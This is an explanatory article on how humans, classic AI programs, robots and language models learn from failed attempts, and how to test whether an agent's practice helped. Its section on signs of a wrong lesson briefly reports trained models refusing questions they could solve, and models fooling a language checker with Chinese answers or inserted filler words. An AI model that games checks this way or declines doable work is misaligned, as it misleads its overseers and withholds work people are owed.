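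Spiller seems to have the stronger case on the main point, that the gap in scores can't show how much people learned. Repeating the experiment with the same scoring doesn't solve this problem. *Learning from failure* (2024), for instance, describes six experiments with 1,306 people, and several of the experiments reproduced the worse performance after failure. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated* that feedback correcting the error reduced the effect.

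Thiel and Semrau (2022), in *Learning from failure feedback for subsequent task performance*, ran a smaller experiment in which people completed number series and were told, at random, that their result was above or below expectations. A week later, the 47 people who remained in the analysis did about equally well on new series whichever message they had received. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the feedback didn't identify which answers were wrong.

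None of this supports the idea that people learn *more* from failure than from success. We also can't infer much about the robot from it, since a robot has no self-esteem to protect and can store a failed attempt as accurately as a successful one.

People are more optimistic about failure than the evidence warrants. *The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure*, a set of 11 experiments with more than 1,800 participants, compared people's estimates with actual statistics. In one experiment, participants vastly overestimated how many nurses, lawyers and teachers pass a licensing exam after failing it, as *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024) reports. Candidates who fail the first time are probably weaker on average, so a low pass rate on later attempts doesn't prove that they learned nothing.

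### Failing before a lesson

Better evidence that failure can help people learn comes from classrooms. In Manu Kapur's "productive failure" method, students try to solve a problem before being taught how, and they usually fail. A teacher then explains the accepted solution, ideally by comparing it with the students' attempts. The comparison group usually gets the same lesson first and solves problems afterwards.

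Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies of this kind in a 2021 meta-analysis. *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation*, the plan for a newer review, gives their main result as an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations (g = 0.36) for students who tried the problem first, on tests of understanding and of applying knowledge to new problems. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried the problem first did better than about 64% of those who had the lesson first.

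The effect was larger when students worked in groups (0.49) and when the lesson built on their own solutions (0.56). Sinha and Kapur found essentially no difference in how well students carried out procedures (−0.03). The average effect for children in the second to fifth grades slightly favoured having the lesson first. In *Probing boundary conditions of Productive Failure*, Mazziotti, Rummel and colleagues (2019) also describe the earlier results for younger students as mixed, and note that those studies didn't include group work or compare students' solutions with the accepted one.

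The pattern fits the four-step example. Students who only fail know that something is wrong with their approach, and they learn what it is from a lesson that builds on their attempts. The tabletop robot has no teacher in its free hour, so it would need another way to learn from its misses.

But these studies don't compare failure with success. Nearly everyone in the first group fails, so the benefit might come from attempting an answer rather than from failing. Fishbach describes experiments in which people who tried to answer a question before seeing the answer learned more than people who saw both together. She concludes that failing teaches more than passive study but less than succeeding. The comparison with passive study is well supported, but the comparison with success relies partly on the two-answer task that Spiller criticised.

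Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis may also have missed relevant studies, according to the plan for the newer review, because they searched Google Scholar for work that cited certain papers on productive failure. *Learning with a digital escape room game* mentions several studies that found no benefit for remembering or applying what students had learned.

Productive failure has also had some success outside Kapur's own field of mathematics teaching. *DIY productive failure* (Chowrira, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tested it in a first-year university biology course, where the regular instructors designed the lessons. One class of 295 students used it for two topics, while another class of 279 learned the same topics through the course's usual active-learning methods. The paper reports that productive failure improved performance. But the study compared two existing classes, so differences between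 them could explain some of the effect.

Direct replications are scarce. FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only one direct replication of a 2009 study by Kapur. Kapur carried it out himself, and it was successful.

*Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning* (Loibl and Leuders, 2025) tried to extend an earlier result about teaching variance to teaching how to update probabilities on new evidence. The study assigned 75 students to four groups, varying whether the problem came before the lesson and whether the lesson discussed typical student solutions. It found no effect of either. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.36 only about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence against productive failure in general.

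The paper attributes the null result to two problems. The students recalled what they already knew about probability, but they didn't explore different solutions or notice what they were missing. The lesson also discussed mistakes they hadn't made.

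## Drawing lessons from failed attempts

A robot can learn from its failed attempts without a teacher. It can work out what went wrong and change its plan, count the attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve, or become less likely to do the same thing again. These methods need very different amounts of information about the failure, and each can lead the robot to learn something false.

### Explaining the failure and repairing the plan

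The most demanding method has four steps:

1. Before acting, record what each step of the plan should achieve.
2. After a failure, compare the record with what happened and find the faulty step.
3. Change the plan so that the cause of the failure is gone, and try again.
4. Store the lesson where a similar situation will bring it up.

An early example is HACKER, a program that wrote and debugged its own programs for moving simulated blocks. HACKER started with one program for putting a block X on a block Y (Sussman, 1973, *Progress Report*). A comment in that program listed the move's requirements, a clear top on X and enough space on Y, but the program did nothing to meet them.

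Suppose HACKER's task is to put block A on block B while block C is on A. The move produces an error, so HACKER checks the comment against the scene and finds that A's top isn't clear. It adds code to clear the top first. Since it has no program for that either, it builds one from the definition of a clear top: for every block on X, put that block somewhere else. A failure involving one block therefore produces a routine that can also clear several blocks or a whole pile.

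Finding the faulty step can be harder. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, HACKER first writes a plan that puts A on B and marks this result as protected. The next step is to lift B, which requires moving A off it, and the protection forbids that. The failure shows up when HACKER tries to clear B, but the mistake was putting A on B too early. HACKER finds no other way to carry out the step, concludes that the order is wrong, and swaps the two halves of the plan.

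A plan that works can also need repair. Suppose A and B should both sit on C. If HACKER puts A in the middle, it has to push A to the edge to make room for B. Moving A twice in a row suggests that A should have gone to the edge in the first place, so HACKER edits the plan to put it there. Sussman had not yet coded the debugging knowledge behind the tower and this last example when he wrote the report. His thesis from later that year, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presents HACKER as a program that improves with practice and keeps a library of procedures indexed by the types of problem they solve.

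HACKER had two advantages over a real robot. When a move failed, the simulation returned an error message identifying the exact condition violated, such as "top not clear"; a camera doesn't produce such messages. HACKER's knowledge of the blocks was also correct.

### Storing a failure where it will be recalled

CHEF, a program that Kristian Hammond developed in the 1980s, planned Szechwan recipes by adapting old ones. To plan a stir-fry with beef and crisp broccoli, it adapted a recipe for beef with green beans. In a simulation of the new recipe, the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced this to the beef, which releases liquid as it fries, and repaired the recipe by frying the two separately and combining them afterwards.

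CHEF then filed the failure under the features that predict it, roughly meat and a crisp vegetable in the same stir-fry. If it had used the label "soggy broccoli", it would have retrieved the lesson only after ruining another dish. When CHEF later planned chicken with snow peas, it anticipated the liquid and started from the repaired recipe.

When a ball hits the front of the chest, the tabletop robot should similarly store the failure under "dropping something into a narrow opening", so that it recalls the lesson before dropping a spoon.

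CHEF could learn this from one failure because its causal knowledge already included the fact that frying meat releases liquid. Without such knowledge, it would have had to ruin many dishes to determine whether the beef, the wok or the broccoli caused the problem. The main limitation of explaining and repairing failures is that the agent must already understand the situation fairly well.

### Diagnosis by language models

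A language model can supply much of the causal knowledge that Sussman and Hammond had to write by hand. In RATs, a robot system by Zhang and colleagues, several language-model agents write a program for the robot, run it, verify the result and diagnose any failure.

Before the attempt, a planner estimates the chance of success and names the step most likely to fail. The planner's instructions include the usual success rate, about 30–40%, and a warning against always predicting about 0.8, because constant predictions are useless. After the attempt, a verifier judges each step using the step's purpose, the relevant code, values recorded during the run, and images from before and after, so it can tell a failed grasp from a good grasp followed by a bad placement.

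If the task failed, a diagnoser names the first failed step and suggests a repair. What happens next depends on the kind of fault:

- For a fault in the code, another agent edits the program and keeps the parts that worked.
- For a fault in the plan, the planner revises the plan.
- For a physical difficulty that keeps coming back, such as one awkward grasp, a separate agent practises just that movement from the same starting position.

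Many repairs only change a number. When the robot failed to lift a toothpaste tube, the diagnoser found that the program had placed the grasp 2.5 centimetres too high for such a thin object, and suggested lowering it to the tube's height or one centimetre below. When the robot failed to lift a videocassette, the diagnoser found that the program had lowered the grasp by 3.5 centimetres, which put it below the tabletop, and suggested lowering it by only 1.5 or 2 centimetres. A general lesson to grasp lower would have helped with the tube but made the videocassette grasp worse.

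RATs stores each failure with the task, the objects, the failed step, the explanation and some of the code. It then condenses related failures into short lessons that cover when the lesson applies, what not to do, and what to do instead. For example, the tabletop robot might learn that when dropping a ball into an open drawer, it shouldn't let go above the front edge, but should carry the ball two centimetres further. RATs also records how often it applied each lesson and how often the lesson helped. It instructs the planner to follow a relevant lesson if the lesson has been used at least twice and helped at least half the time, or if it helped very recently.

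Some failures lead to new code. Early in one run, the robot failed to open the drawer of a side table, so the system wrote two helper functions, one to work out which way a drawer should slide and one to choose a suitable grip for pulling. The first takes the direction from the drawer to the robot and rounds it to the nearest axis. The robot used both functions to open a drawer in a later round of play and a cabinet in the evaluation.

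Over 50 rounds, the failure memory grew to 70 failed episodes and 121 lessons. Every five rounds, another agent merges or deletes lessons that repeat each other. In a ten-round sample, the diagnoser accounted for 40% of all the text the models processed and condensing failures into lessons accounted for 19%, while proposing tasks accounted for 2%. Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of play and different execution systems, but these comparisons don't isolate the contribution of the failure memory.

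### Treating a miss as a hit

An agent can relabel a failed attempt without knowing why it failed. If the robot aims for the drawer and the ball ends up behind the cup, the attempt is still a good example of how to get a ball behind the cup. Forestier and colleagues' goal-exploring robots reuse past attempts in a similar way.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this into a method for training goal-conditioned policies:

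1. Choose a goal and make an attempt.
2. Store every step of the attempt with the original goal and its rewards.
3. Pick a state that the agent actually reached, and store the steps again as if that state had been the goal.
4. Train the policy on both sets of records.

The method needs a way to determine which goal a state satisfies. It also needs an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions the agent chose for some other purpose.

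Their simplest example is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. An action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It receives −1 for every step that doesn't reach the target. Suppose the start is 0000 and the target is 1011, and the agent flips the second bit, the fourth, the second again and then the first:

0000 → 0100 → 0101 → 0001 → 1001

With the original target, all four rewards are −1, so the agent can't tell good moves from bad ones. Replacing the target with 1001 changes the last reward to 0, which gives the agent evidence that flipping the first bit is a good move when only that bit differs from the target. With enough such examples, a neural network can learn the general rule of flipping whichever bits differ.

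The standard algorithm that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested could solve the problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A row of 50 bits has about 10¹⁵ possible states, so an agent would practically never hit the target by chance.

The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. Without relabelling, the algorithm learned none of these tasks. Adding a novelty bonus helped somewhat, but only with sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although half of the practice attempts at the pick-up task began with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the pick-up policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in its observations.

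The best replacement goals were states that the arm reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight for each step. With more than eight, performance fell because too few of the records still had the original goal. Relabelling also helped when the researchers cared about only one goal, but the arm learned faster if it practised many.

These results are strong evidence that failed attempts can be useful, but they don't show that failures teach more than successes. Relabelling treats failures as successes at different goals, because these algorithms learn little when every attempt fails. Andrychowicz and colleagues say only that people learn almost as much from an undesired outcome as from a desired one.

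### How relabelling misleads in a random world

The robot arm's simulator was predictable, but when outcomes depend on luck, relabelling can make a poor method look good. This is because it adds an attempt to a goal's record only when the attempt happened to reach that goal.

Suppose the tabletop robot has two ways of getting the ball into the drawer. Placing it works 30% of the time. Bouncing it off the corner of the chest sends it in a random direction, and it lands in the drawer 10% of the time. The robot tries each method 100 times with the drawer as its goal. It also bounces the ball 900 times with other goals, and 90 of those bounces land in the drawer. The robot stores each attempt once with its original goal and once with the goal it reached.

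| Records with the goal "ball in the drawer" | Placing | Bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| Successes under the original goal | 30 | 10 |
| Failures under the original goal | 70 | 90 |
| Successes that relabelling adds | 30 | 100 |
| Apparent success rate | 46% | 55% |
| True success rate | 30% | 10% |

The robot would conclude that bouncing is the better method. Counting the 810 other bounces that missed the drawer would correct this, but relabelling records them as attempts to reach wherever the ball went.

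One remedy is to choose replacement goals without looking at the outcome. If the robot checked all 1,000 bounces against the drawer goal, it would find 100 successes and get the correct rate, 10%. However, most relabelled attempts would still be failures. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried something close to this, choosing replacement goals at random from everything the arm had encountered so far. It worked less well than their other versions, but their simulator was predictable, so there was no bias for it to remove.

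Relabelling is now a routine option for training goal-conditioned policies, and the goals no longer have to be coordinates. A model that can interpret video can describe a robot's failed attempt in a sentence, which becomes the new goal for that attempt. This suits exploratory goals well, since nobody needed the robot to achieve the original goal. But the robot will collect many examples of whatever it tends to do by accident, and if the model describes an attempt incorrectly, the robot will learn to associate that description with the wrong behaviour.

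### Making failed answers less likely

Sometimes an agent learns only that an attempt was wrong. This is common when developers train language models on mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely.

A widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

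A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores for a group of eight are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rarer outcomes get larger scores, so a failure counts for more than a success only when the model usually succeeds. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

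Lowering the probability of a wrong answer must raise the probability of something else. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what that is. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token an internal score, or logit, that determines its probability. If the model chose a token y with probability π(y) and the answer was wrong, training changes the logits in proportion to

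−π(y)(1 − π(y)) for the chosen token, and +π(v)π(y) for every other token v

Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.2, and it writes "6", which is wrong. The changes are −0.25 for "6", +0.15 for "7" and +0.10 for "2". "7" gets a larger increase than "2" because the model already gave it a higher probability, although the failure contains no information about which of the two is better. If the model had instead written "7" and been right, the changes would be +0.21 for "7", −0.15 for "6" and −0.06 for "2". A success therefore also pushes down alternatives that might have been correct.

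Learning from failure in this way therefore depends on the model's existing knowledge. It works well if the right answer is already among the model's likely alternatives, and poorly if the model would never generate it.

### Training on failures alone

To separate the two effects, Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on only its successes or only its failures. They had to switch off the normalisation because it would have given a group of only failures a score of zero. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model answered correctly at least once in 1 or 256 tries. MATH is a large set of competition-style problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set of 30.

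| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model improved greatly on its first try at MATH problems without any training on a correct answer. But learning from failures wasn't clearly better than learning from successes on the first try, since it was 1.6 points ahead on MATH and 1.6 behind on AIME. The advantage is in the columns for 256 tries. Training on successes made the model repeat what had worked and lose other correct approaches, while training on failures kept them. (On AIME, the gain from 46.7 to 53.3 is only two problems.)

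An agent that plays to prepare for unknown tasks should care about keeping its alternatives, so this result favours learning from failure. The agent should still learn from successes too, because performance dropped after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when successes kept a tenth of their usual weight. Zhu, Xia and colleagues also tested only Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics.

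Later work partly confirms the result. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) applied the same idea to a different training method, which changes the probability of an answer without reference to the question. After 20 steps of training on failures, the model's reasoning contained 6.5 times as many reflections on its own work as before. Training on successes with this method collapsed.

There is less agreement about whether the method damages useful knowledge. *AGPO* (2026) says it protects valid knowledge that appears in wrong answers, but also describes limitations of training on failures alone. *ResRL* (2026) argues that punishing wrong answers indiscriminately can suppress what they share with correct ones. Wrong answers can contain a lot worth keeping. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) trained a model to imitate 19,000 answers with wrong results, and the model improved substantially, though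 it remained 5–10% behind one that imitated correct answers.

### Failures that are nearly right

If wrong answers differ in how much they got right, training should probably not treat them alike. According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), plausible wrong answers are much more effective in training than other wrong answers. An additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one during one critical phase of training. This is the most direct support in this literature for the claim that models learn more from failures than from successes, but it applies only to that phase, and part of the benefit was that the model got better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

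Near misses could also help with groups in which every answer is wrong. *Know What You Know* (2026) starts from a simple fix, which is to give every answer in such a group a base score of −1 instead of 0. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead try to identify the more promising failures. They found that when a model was about to solve a problem for the first time, its failed answers tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning. They measure this by dividing the average number of plausible next tokens in the first fifth of an answer by the average for the whole answer, and they penalise failures more strongly when this ratio is high. They reason that a penalty is more likely to redirect the model where it was still uncertain.

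With this method, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 10 percentage points on AIME 2024 (about three problems) and 6.6 on AIME 2025 (about two). The evidence that early uncertainty predicts a breakthrough is mixed. Early uncertainty separated the two kinds of failure within a batch fairly well, but of two training runs from the same starting point, the one with more early uncertainty solved 120 new training problems and the other about 118.

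### Choosing a method

The tabletop robot can choose a method by what it knows after a miss.

| What the robot knows | Suitable method | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which step failed, and a likely cause | Explain and repair | Roughly correct knowledge of causes |
| Where the ball ended up, but not why | Relabel | Outcomes that mostly repeat, and a policy that takes goals as input |
| Only that the attempt failed | Make the attempt less likely | Many attempts, and a good alternative it already considers likely |

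With about 120 attempts in a free hour, the robot should explain its failures where it can, because explanation can work from a single example. It can also relabel the same attempts with almost no extra effort. Training to make failed attempts less likely suits a language model that can write thousands of answers to problems with automatic checks, but it would be a slow way to learn about one drawer.

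### Signs of a wrong lesson

An agent that blames the wrong step will usually see the same failure again after the repair. If the ball keeps slipping out while the arm is moving, and slowing the arm down doesn't help, the grip is probably too weak. The fault can lie well before the step that fails, as with HACKER's tower. Changing one thing at a time makes such mistakes easier to find. An agent can also misplace blame when it records how often each function succeeds. If it counts a failure against a function that locates objects whenever the whole task fails, that function will look unreliable just because the gripper works badly.

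Giving up a method that works is harder to notice, because the agent gets no more evidence about a method it has stopped using. RATs hides a skill from its planner after at least ten uses with a success rate of 20% or less. A skill with a true success rate of 40% has about a 17% chance of meeting that condition at its tenth use. RATs can also make the opposite error. It promotes a skill after three uses if at least half succeeded, and a skill with a true success rate of only 20% has about a 10% chance of meeting that condition.

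Penalties can also teach an agent to stop trying. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and refusing scores 0. A model that is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 by answering, so it does better by refusing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes research in which penalties of this kind led models to refuse questions they could still solve. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their simple reward with one based on distance, which penalised moving the box the wrong way, the arm in some experiments learned not to touch the box at all. A robot with exploratory goals is especially vulnerable to this because it is likely to fail at many of them. A sudden drop in the number of things it attempts is therefore a warning sign, even if its success rate is rising.

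Sometimes a goal fails because the test is wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject. The tabletop robot should treat its test as possibly faulty if a goal fails every time even though the images look right.

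A single failure may be bad luck, so the robot should usually repeat an attempt unchanged before repairing anything. Otherwise, a useless repair can seem to work, because a method that succeeds 80% of the time would probably have succeeded on the next attempt anyway. RATs' record of how often a lesson helped could have the same problem. If a lesson counts as helpful whenever an attempt using it succeeds, a useless lesson will tend to pass the 50% threshold on any goal the robot already reaches more than half the time. To find out whether a lesson helps, the robot would also have to make some attempts without it.

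## Testing whether the agent learned anything useful

After the tabletop robot's free hour, its owner asks it to put a spoon in the drawer, and it succeeds on the first try. This doesn't show that the hour was useful, because the robot might have done just as well before it. Reaching 30 of the 50 goals it set itself would also be weak evidence, because the robot may have chosen easy goals or become good at things nobody needs.

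### Comparisons that isolate the effect of play

A sound test starts with identical copies of the robot, lets them spend the hour in different ways, and then gives them all the same tasks. These tasks should be held out, meaning that the playing robot did not receive them during practice. Suppose the owner has ten of them. The numbers below are invented.

| How the copy spent the hour | Average success on the ten tasks |
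|---|---|
| Standing still | 20% |
| Moving at random | 24% |
| Pursuing its own goals | 35% |
| Pursuing its own goals, then losing everything it learned | 20% |
| Practising one of the ten tasks | 24% |

The playing copy's 15-point lead over the idle copy shows that the hour helped. Random movement accounts for 4 of those points, since a robot also learns something about objects by knocking them about, and having goals accounts for the other 11. If the owner erases what the playing copy learned and its success rate falls back to 20%, the lead must have come from that learning rather than from an accidental difference between the copies.

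Some studies compare an agent that chooses its own goals with one with random goals. This tests whether the first agent chooses well, but it can't show whether having goals is useful, because both agents have them.

The last row of the table shows a copy that put the same effort into practising the spoon task. It now succeeds at that task 60% of the time but remains at 20% on the other nine, so its average is (60 + 9 × 20)/10 = 24%. Play did better here only because nobody knew which task would come up. If the owner had known it would be the spoon task, practising it would have been the best use of the hour.

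Practice and testing also have to stay separate. *S3Gym* (2026), a set of games for testing whether language models can improve themselves, has an easier version of each game for exploring and a stricter one for evaluation. The two versions use different random seeds, and nothing from the evaluation enters the model's memory or training data. *S3Gym* measures improvement by subtracting the original model's score from the average evaluation score after a given number of practice cycles.

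The number of robots matters as well as the number of trials. If researchers test one robot 1,000 times after an hour of play and it succeeds 35% of the time, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. That figure applies only to this robot, which may have found a good way to open drawers by luck in its first minute. To estimate how much an hour of play usually helps, researchers need to test several copies that each play separately.

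### Novelty search in a maze

An early experiment showed that a search can do better by ignoring its objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their algorithm repeatedly scored networks and made altered copies of the best ones. In the objective-driven version, the score was

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the exit at the end of its run and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In the other version, novelty search, the score ignored the exit:

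ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot ended up, μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest places where other robots had ended up, and dist is the squared distance between two places. If the three nearest places are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the score is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.7. A robot that stops in a corner where many others ended up scores close to 0.

The mazes had dead ends close to the exit. Under the objective-driven score, a robot in one of these dead ends looks nearly successful, and the changes that would lead it out lower its score at first. Under novelty search, reaching the dead end earns a lower score once several robots have been there.

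| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as objective-driven search (18,274 versus 56,334 on average). *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later compared the two methods on other mazes. In a maze the paper calls very hard, novelty search succeeded in 85 of 100 runs and objective-driven search in none. In an even more deceptive maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 runs, while objective-driven and random search always failed.

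This is strong evidence that aiming straight at a target can be worse than ignoring it, and the comparison is fair, since both versions used the same algorithm with the same settings. It is weaker evidence for exploratory goals, because no robot in novelty search has a goal of its own. The researchers also checked whether each robot had reached the exit and stopped when one did, so the result shows that the search came across a solution, not that an agent learned something it could use on a later task.

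The results also depended on how novelty was measured. Final position suits a task that consists of reaching a place, and it didn't have to be precise. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only which of 16 squares a robot ended in, novelty search still solved the hard maze, though it took about three times as long. When they measured novelty by distance from the exit, so that all places equally far away counted as the same, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

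Removing the outer walls let robots wander into empty space, where they could always reach a new stopping point without learning anything about the maze. The tabletop robot has the same problem if it can roll the ball off the table, because the ball can stop in endless places on the floor.

### Fifty rounds of robot play

After 50 rounds of play, Zhang and colleagues froze the skill library of their robot system, RATs, and switched off the part that proposes tasks. They then tested RATs on 60 held-out tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, with ten starting arrangements per task. RATs succeeded in 43.8% of the 600 trials. CaP-Agent0, a simpler system in which a language model writes robot programs without having practised, succeeded in 23.2%.

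That gain of 20.6 points reflects both the kind of practice and RATs' better way of carrying out tasks, which has its own planning, checking and diagnosis. A second experiment separates the two by testing each system with each kind of practice. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Practice before the test | CaP-Agent0 | RATs execution system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 36.3 |
| 50 rounds of random tasks | 24.7 | 38.3 |
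| 50 rounds of tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3 | 44.3 |

(The right-hand column comes from five trials per task instead of ten, which presumably explains why its last figure differs slightly from 43.8.)

The execution system alone adds 13.1 points, and play adds another 8.0, which is well under half of the headline gain. Play helped CaP-Agent0 by about the same amount. None of this changed the language model itself, and CaP-Agent0 received only the skill library, so the no-practice row also shows the effect of removing the library. Without it, CaP-Agent0's success rate falls from 32.3% back to 23.2%.

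Random practice added only 1.5 points for CaP-Agent0, which could easily be chance. This raises doubts about Sloman's minimal design, which also picks goals at random. RATs chose tasks by scoring them for novelty and intermediate difficulty, so the experiment favours scoring goals over picking them at random. It doesn't test whether having goals is better than moving about without any, because the agent was also given tasks in the random condition.

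Practice on chosen tasks beat practice on random ones by 7.6 points, which is almost three standard errors if all 600 trials are independent. They may not be, because each task accounts for ten trials. The comparison also appears to use only one library for each kind of practice, and a second round of play might have produced a noticeably better or worse one.

The gain was also uneven. With CaP-Agent0, scores on the two groups of tasks that test handling of different objects rose from 27% to 51% and from 31% to 47%. Scores on the other four groups rose by 0 to 6 points. In one group that tests spatial arrangements, practice on random tasks led to a higher score than practice on chosen ones (32% versus 23%).

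#### The price of practice

Fifty rounds of play used about 30 million tokens, or 0.5 million for each of the 60 test tasks. CaP-Agent0 normally uses about 1.6 million tokens on a task, with up to ten turns to write and revise its program. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a CaP-Agent0 that had not played 15 turns, to see whether using the extra tokens at test time would help as much. Its success rate rose to only 26.0%, compared with 32.3% for ten turns plus the library from play.

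If token use is proportional to the number of turns, this comparison slightly favours the unpractised system, because 15 turns would use 2.4 million tokens per task, while play plus ten turns would use 2.1 million. But the result depends on how many tasks follow the play. With six tasks instead of 60, play would use 5 million tokens per task, about three times as many as the task itself.

The experiment also omits the strongest comparison, a copy of the agent that uses 30 million tokens to practise assigned tasks of the same kind and saves skills from them. Extra retries are a weak substitute for deliberate practice because the agent carries nothing over from them to the next task.

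#### Other simulators and a real robot

Both exploration and testing took place in LIBERO-PRO, so the 60 test tasks were new but the surroundings were familiar. A harder test moved the library to RoboSuite, a different simulator, where CaP-Agent0 attempted each of seven tasks 50 times.

| Task in RoboSuite | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 68% | 84% |
| Stack cubes | 46% | 60% |
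| Restack cubes | 34% | 46% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 10% | 34% |
| Assemble a nut | 0% | 0% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 24% | 20% |
| Average | 40.3% | 49.1% |

Performance on wiping had no room to improve. The library evidently contained nothing that helped with nut assembly, although there was plenty of room for improvement. Successes at passing an object fell from 12 to 10, which means little.

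The largest gain came in lifting with two arms, although the robot had practised with only one. In the successful attempt that Zhang and colleagues examined, the language model wrote new code with a structure similar to the library's functions, but the code didn't call any of them. This may be a useful kind of transfer, but good example code from another source might have helped as much.

With the library, a real robot picked up a cube and placed it in a bowl in 31 of 80 attempts, up from 24 of 80 without it. That difference could be luck. A library from play in another simulator, MolmoSpaces, gave a clearer result on two other tasks. The robot swapped two cubes in 7 of 30 attempts, up from 0, and closed a drawer in 8 of 30, up from 2. It had practised closing drawers in simulation, so that test was fairly close to its play.

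Play also hurt performance on some tasks. In MolmoSpaces itself, the library raised CaP-Agent0's success at closing things from 36% to 62%, but lowered its success at picking things up from 23% to 14%. With the full RATs system, picking fell from 45% to 37%. The full system's programs used at least one learned skill in 391 of 400 test runs, so frequent use of the library doesn't prove that it helps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can hurt performance when it doesn't fit the task.

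### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues tested language-model agents that received no practice tasks. Each agent, which they call Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant with a simulated body on an island. The island has raised platforms, a tall column named the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the software clears the assistant's conversation and resets the island. Only the agent's files remain, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

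Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there. Each agent then took four one-hour tests, with a different assigned goal in each. Thirteen otherwise identical agents with empty memories took the same tests.

| Goal | After 30 hours | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
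| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |

Thirteen agents per group is a small sample, but each agent had its own history, so testing them samples play better than testing one robot hundreds of times. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row (8 versus 2) would occur about 4% of the time.

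Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers. To build more, an agent has to know that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough. An agent is unlikely to have learned this from its training text, because real rocks don't do it. But it could find out during the test, so part of the experienced agents' advantage was a head start. One inexperienced agent noticed an extra cube after putting the rock down, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and built five towers within the hour.

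#### Erasing one piece of knowledge

The agents' model never changed, so anything they learned had to be in their files, where Cloos and colleagues could remove it. They took three agents, deleted every mention of one technique or belief from each agent's memory, and ran the edited and intact versions five times on each goal.

Without its notes on breaking the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Erasing only those notes is more informative than erasing everything because it shows which ability depended on that discovery.

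After Agent 1 lost its notes on how to throw while jumping, it needed 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire by throwing, up from 60 seconds. But when it was free to climb, it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable. Learning a technique that is useful for one task can therefore keep an agent from using a better one for another.

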